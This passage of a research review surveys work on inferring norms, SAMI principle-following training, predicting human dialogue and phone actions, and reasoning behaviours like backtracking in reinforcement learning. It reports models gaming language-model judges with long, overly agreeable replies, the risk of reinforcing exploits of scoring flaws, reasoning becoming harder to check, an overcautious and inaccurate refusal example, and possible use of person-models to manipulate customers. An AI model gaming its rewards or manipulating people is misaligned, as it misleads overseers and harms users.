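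Working out such an agreement in every case would be slow, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system follow simple rules in ordinary situations and simulate a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. They tested this with four models on 240 cases, such as whether to open the protected file of a colleague who cannot be reached. Simulating a negotiation almost always gave the right answer but used the most text. Following rules used little text but did badly on the hard cases. Letting the model choose between the two methods gave results in between.

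The researchers wrote the correct answers and based them on the contractualist solution, so the success of simulated bargaining is partly built in. The approach also requires knowing what each person would gain, which an assistant often has to infer from behaviour. A true altruist may value the other player's money more than her own, which changes the product. Contractualism therefore still needs the kind of inference that SCAI attempts, but it uses the result as evidence about people's interests rather than taking their current behaviour as the standard.

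The inference can be more explicit than in SCAI. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (2024), agents harvest apples beside a river and calculate a separate probability for each of 68 possible norms. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after watching others act.

When the others followed five norms, the learner accepted 83% of them within 300 steps, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it inferred a ban on moving when the river was very dirty, because regular cleaning meant nobody ever moved under that condition. Explicit probabilities make such errors easier to find, but the method needs a list of possible norms in advance and assumes everyone shares the same ones. It also does not determine which norms are worth following, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that some are harmful.

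All these results come from simulations, and simulated people can differ a good deal from real ones. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 user simulators with real users of AI assistants. On coding tasks, the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246, on a scale where two samples of real users differed by 0.028. SCAI's simulated users, who always made the same offer, were far simpler than these simulators.

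### SAMI: training a model to follow principles

An assistant that has a principle, whether from a constitution or from observation, still has to follow it. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024), which Gandhi also co-authored, introduced SAMI, a training method for this. The usual methods need either examples of good answers or people or models to label which of two answers is better. SAMI needs neither, because it relies on a weak link that a base model already has between a written principle and the behaviour it describes.

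A language model first writes principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into different constitutions. The model in training then answers the same query under each constitution. Training makes each answer more probable under its own constitution than under the others. This raises the mutual information between constitutions and answers, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so SAMI raises a lower bound on it:

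I(Y; C | x) ≥ E[ (1/N) Σⱼ log( π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / ((1/N) Σₖ π(yⱼ | x, cₖ)) ) ]

Here x is the query, cⱼ is one of N constitutions, yⱼ is the answer written under it, and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The full objective averages this with a second comparison, which holds the constitution fixed and varies the answer.

Suppose one constitution calls for harmless answers and another for harmful ones. The probabilities below are far higher than those of real answers, but only their ratios matter.

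| | Harmless constitution | Harmful constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written under the harmless constitution | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answer written under the harmful constitution | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average in each row is 0.5, so each answer contributes log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the model ignored the constitutions, every entry would be the same and the score would be log(1) = 0. The two rows count equally, so the objective rewards following the harmful constitution as much as the harmless one. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help train models to follow harmful principles, but they expect the ability to follow principles to do more good than harm.

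They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on dialogue. After three iterations, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the base model's for 66% of the queries from a helpfulness dataset and 77% of those from a harmlessness dataset. Against a version of Mistral with standard instruction training, its win rates were about 55% and 57%. Each set had 250 queries, so the 55% result could easily be due to chance.

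GPT-4 judged only which answer fitted the principles better. In one example, someone asks how to pick a lock. The base model gives instructions, while the trained model recommends a locksmith and says that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions, a doubtful claim. An answer can fit a principle of harmlessness and still be inaccurate or needlessly cautious.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 70B, a larger model, to summarize posts according to principles such as "talk like a pirate". It beat its base model 60% of the time on the fifteen principles used in training and 63% of the time on five it had not been trained on. With a chain of thought, it won 68% and 67% of the time. The model had therefore learned something about following principles in general, at least for styles of summary.

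Too much training can make the model produce gibberish, because text can clearly distinguish one constitution from another without being good. The researchers kept training very short to prevent this, and the final Mistral model was only six updates away from its base model.

### Predicting what people say and do

Gandhi then returned to real people's behaviour. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to predict the next line of a conversation. They used 11,118 dialogues that people had written to reflect everyday talk, and compared two kinds of training. In one, a language model judged how well the predicted line matched the real one in meaning and information. The other directly raised the probability of the real line.

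They tried both with and without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought z, the probability of the real line y after a conversation x is an average over all the thoughts the model might have had, which is impractical to calculate. They therefore trained on a lower bound:

log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)].

If two equally likely thoughts give the real line probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the left side is log(0.25) = −1.39 and the right side is −1.61. Raising the right side rewards thoughts that make the real line more likely.

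The table shows the average log-probability of real lines (closer to zero is better) and how often two human judges preferred the model's line to the real one.

| Training | Log-probability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, no chain of thought | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, chain of thought | −10.2 | 0% |
| Probability of the real line, no chain of thought | −1.72 | 47.25% |
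| Probability of the real line, chain of thought | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Models trained on the judge's score learned to exploit it with long, repetitive and overly agreeable replies, and using a chain of thought made this worse. A chain of thought helped models trained to predict the real line, but the improvement of 2.5 points in win rate on 100 samples is too small to mean much.

Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) predicted users' next actions in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. Omar Shaikh conceived the project. Gandhi helped with the data labelling, modelling ideas and framing, and built a version that learns continuously. The data were 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in 2021. An image-reading model turned them into about 360,000 descriptions of actions.

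Their system, LongNAP, reasons about what the user is doing, searches its notes on the user's past behaviour, and predicts the next eight actions. Its reward depends on how closely the predictions match what the user then did. With a separate model for each person, LongNAP scored 0.38 out of 1 for similarity, against 0.27 for the best alternative, a prompted Gemini model. About 17% of its predictions matched the user's actions well, as did 26% of the most confident tenth. LongNAP also outperformed Gemini for people it had not trained on, but by less.

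A language model judged the matches during training, the kind of reward that failed in the dialogue study. Human judges still preferred LongNAP's predictions in 79% of comparisons, perhaps because the language model judge was much stronger. Shaikh and colleagues warn that longer training could lead LongNAP to exploit that judge.

Phone screenshots pose greater privacy risks than the written dialogues because they can show bank accounts and private messages, including messages from people who never agreed to take part. The researchers worked on secure servers with ethics approval, and they suggest running such systems on users' own devices or removing private details before sending data elsewhere.

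A correct prediction can also be unhelpful. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator, who may not want an assistant that helps them procrastinate. SCAI has the same problem with groups, because what people do is an imperfect guide to what they want.

Accurate predictions could also serve someone else's purposes. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that their method could model individuals, given enough of a person's conversations. A company with such a model could test many messages on it and send the one most likely to get a customer to agree. Even predictions slightly better than guessing could benefit the company when used on millions of people. Keeping the data on the user's device would not prevent this if the company also controlled the assistant.

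## Teaching language models to search and check their work, 2023–2026

In the dialogue study, a chain of thought made some models better at predicting people and others worse. Gandhi had been studying what makes written reasoning useful since 2023, mostly with games and puzzles whose answers a program can check.

### Prompts, proofs and written-out searches

In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) began by prompting Codex, an OpenAI model for code, with two worked examples of very simple two-player games. A program wrote out the reasoning in each example, which was to calculate each move's average value to the opponent, assume that the opponent would make the best one, and choose the best reply. For games with hidden information, the examples also showed how to infer what the opponent knew from their move.

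Given examples, Codex chose the best reply in all 35 new games in which both players move at once, such as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Without examples, it did so in 10, or 17 when told to think step by step. It also got 33 of 35 right when the researchers gave the players a goal absent from the examples, maximizing the difference between their payoffs. However, the researchers told Codex in the prompt that its opponent was naive, so the result mostly shows that it could apply a given procedure to new numbers.

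The researchers also had 11 people bargain with three versions of the model over hats, books and balls. The version that tracked what its partner seemed to value earned 7.6 points on average. The version without this step earned 6.7, and the version given examples that contained no reasoning earned 4.8. The partners also earned slightly more, so the model does not seem to have gained by leaving them worse off, though the sample is small.

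*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LogicGuide, which stops a language model from drawing invalid conclusions, something a prompt can't do. It uses a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from given assumptions. The model first translates the problem into formal statements. Whenever the model starts an inference, the prover lists the conclusions that follow in one step, and the model has to pick one. On 60 problems about which calendar actions are permitted or required, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 80.0% with LogicGuide. The model can still mistranslate the problem or take valid steps that never reach the goal.

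Poesia and colleagues then trained LLaMA 13B on its own solutions to true-or-false questions. A model can guess half of these correctly, so its right answers often come with bad reasoning, and training on every solution with a right answer brought no meaningful gain. Training only on solutions that the prover certified raised accuracy to up to 86%.

These methods supply the reasoning procedure from outside the model. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to train the model to carry out the procedure itself. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

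A small model trained on 500,000 searches by simple algorithms, written out as text with every dead end and backtrack, solved 51.27% of new puzzles, although only 57% of those searches had reached the target. Another small model, trained on 500,000 perfect solutions, solved 25.73%. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models trained on searches solved about 36% of a set of puzzles on which the algorithms had failed when generating the data, and about 4% of the puzzles that none of the algorithms could solve.

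Complete searches can be too long for a language model to process, so Stream of Search (SoS) relied on shorter ones that found fewer solutions, as *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes. SoS's comparison with a model trained on solutions also favoured the searching model, which could try many combinations in one long answer. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model equal compute by letting the one trained on solutions make many separate attempts. That model beat the searching model on Countdown but lost on Sudoku. On Countdown, the searching model had copied the inefficient search order of its examples, but it gained more from later reinforcement learning.

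Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, made a general case for training on the search behind an answer. Gandhi is one of the paper's 14 authors, who appear in random order. They argue that language models learn mainly from finished solutions, which for hard problems leave out most of the thinking. They describe the full process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a),

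where q is the question, the z's are the unwritten thoughts, the s's are the steps of the finished solution and a is the answer. An ordinary chain of thought imitates the s's. A "Meta Chain-of-Thought" would also include the z's, with their failed attempts and checks.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot. Contestants had to determine whether some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. A line with about half the points on each side works. The proof is a few sentences long and needs no advanced mathematics, but very few contestants found it. Most tried standard methods that did not work, and published solutions rarely discuss why.

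Xiang and colleagues cite as evidence OpenAI's o1, which wrote longer answers than earlier models and outperformed them most clearly on hard problems. This fits their argument but doesn't show whether the content of the extra text mattered or only its length.

### Four behaviors in Countdown

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown. The models made four attempts at each puzzle and earned 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for the right format. Both started out poor at the game. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

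The researchers looked for the cause in four cognitive behaviors, which the puzzle above can illustrate:

- **Verification** means checking a result, for example by noting that 25 + 30 is 55, which is too high.
- **Backtracking** means abandoning an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting** means breaking the problem into steps, such as first making a small number from 25 and 30.
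- **Backward chaining** means working from the target: 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8.

GPT-4o-mini counted how often each behavior appeared in the models' answers. Even before the training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more than the small Llama but still backtracked little. These differences matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does in some of its successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks is never rewarded for it.

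Two models can differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed Llama's habits directly. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had told to use particular behaviors. They call this priming. They also tried several alternatives:

| What Llama learned from first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | about 30% |
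| Solutions with the behaviors | equal to Qwen or better |
| An empty chain of thought, or filler of matching length | about 30–35% |
| Wrong solutions with the behaviors | same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical text rich in the behaviors | about equal to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the behaviors | limited improvement |

Like the paired stories in BigToM, these comparisons help isolate a cause. The filler results show that giving Llama room for a longer answer was not enough. After Llama had learned all four behaviors, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two rarer.

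The success of wrong solutions seems to conflict with the LogicGuide result, where badly reasoned solutions were of little use. The difference is probably how easy the answers are to guess. A model that reasons badly about a true-or-false question is still rewarded half the time. Guessing rarely solves a Countdown puzzle, so reinforcement learning can correct a model's mistakes as long as the model keeps trying alternatives.

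Training on mathematical text tested whether the behaviors had to come from Countdown itself. Backtracking and verification were rare in a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of such text. Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger relative of the small Qwen, picked out documents that contained the behaviors and rewrote each one as a question, a train of thought and an answer. Llama matched Qwen after training on only 8.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material.

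### How well the causal claim holds up

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining help cause self-improvement. Their evidence is good, but it comes from small models and one game. It is strongest for backtracking, which was in every set of behaviors they primed. They did not test whether the other three would have been enough without it.

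In the experiment with mathematical text, the researchers told Qwen-2.5-32B to include the behaviors when it rewrote the documents that contained them, but gave no such instruction for the control text. Llama may therefore have learned partly from Qwen's own reasoning, and not only from habits already present in web text. Qwen's general style can't explain the result, since the same model rewrote both sets.

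Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, ran an independent test with instruction-tuned models and a later test with the newer Qwen3.5-2B. They used a search program to write solutions with an exact number of backtracks, fine-tuned the models on these, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models reached the following accuracy on Countdown, in per cent:

| Backtracks per example | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-2B |
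|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 | 29.3 |

Llama again did about as well as Qwen once it had suitable examples. Examples of correct solutions without backtracking helped much less, which supports the original claim. But more backtracking was not always better, and every Qwen model did worse with three backtracks than with none. The best number was zero for an easy pattern puzzle and five or ten for Sudoku. Some of the training was erratic. On Sudoku, Qwen-2.5-3B scored 28.9% after examples with five backtracks and 0% after examples with one or ten.

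Cai and colleagues also found that wrong solutions were about as useful as correct ones on most tasks. However, reinforcement learning barely helped when they paired each puzzle with the reasoning for a different puzzle.

Other researchers have adopted the framework. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts the same four behaviors in other Qwen and Llama models, and *Critique-GRPO* (2025) extends the list to six, including summarization.

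### Memory, amplification and new abilities

Qwen might also have an advantage because it has already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test. The model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newly released test, both models' rates were zero. Memorization could explain why Qwen improves on MATH-500 even when the rewards are random, since training may help it recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links this kind of training to memorization shortcuts.

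Memorized answers probably don't explain the Countdown results. The researchers generated the puzzles at random, and memorization by Qwen wouldn't explain why 1,000 examples let Llama catch up. Qwen's habits may still come from its training data. Cai and colleagues suspect that this is why it sometimes corrects itself on Countdown without special preparation. This is consistent with the cognitive behaviors study, which also traces the difference between Qwen and Llama to what the models learned before reinforcement learning.

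Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Much of the dispute concerns what a base model can do with many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one attempt (p = 0.02) has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raised the success rate on one attempt to 60%, the model would seem to have a new ability, although it could already find the solution. Base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies abilities the base model already has, much as SAMI strengthens an existing link between principles and behavior.

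There is some evidence that training can do more than draw out abilities the base model already has. On randomly generated arithmetic problems, Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards took Qwen past the base model's estimated ceiling, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. But they treat success within 16 attempts as a plausible ceiling, and a base model might exceed it with thousands of attempts. Stream of Search also reports a few puzzles that only the trained models solved, though those models may have combined strategies they had already seen.

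Amplification explains the Countdown results well, because priming introduced backtracking to Llama and reinforcement learning made it more frequent. Amplification can also be as useful as a new ability, since a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is of little help when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

The cognitive behaviors study shows how to make self-improvement easier. A small amount of extra data roughly doubled Llama's final score, and developers could use the same approach to make a dangerous model more capable. The study also suggests that early training data can determine which habits later training amplifies. Developers could use this to encourage careful checking, but reinforcement learning will also strengthen bad habits that raise the score, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

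Qwen's checking became harder to see during training. At first it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without such comments until it found the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the more general point that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that people can check the written reasoning or that the answer depends on it.

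### BoxingGym: experiments and explanations

In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can decide what to measure and make sense of noisy results, as scientists must. Gandhi and Michael Li contributed equally to the paper. The benchmark has ten simulated environments, including the spread of a disease, the populations of predators and prey, and people's moral judgments. A model chooses up to ten experiments, sees the result of each, and predicts new outcomes.

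The researchers score an experiment d by its expected information gain:

EIG(d) = E[H(θ) − H(θ | y, d)].

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, y is the result of the experiment, and H measures uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about which is true. An experiment that would settle which is true has an expected gain of one bit. If both theories predict the same result, the gain is zero. The researchers compare the model's choice with the best of 100 random experiments.

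Of the six models tested, GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments. After ten experiments, models often predicted better without background information about what they were studying, in some cases because models given that information made a wrong assumption and kept to it. A version of GPT-4o that could write and fit statistical models was not consistently better than GPT-4o alone, and it tended to choose statistical models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

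OpenThinker models, fine-tuned on mathematics and code, did worse than ordinary Qwen models. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow set of checkable problems may have weakened their broader abilities. All six models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

The benchmark also tests whether a model can explain what it has found. After ten experiments, the model writes a short explanation for a "novice", a copy of GPT-4o that makes predictions from the explanation alone. The novices did worse than the models that had run the experiments. Explanations helped them predict how animals grow, but were much less useful for predicting moral judgments.
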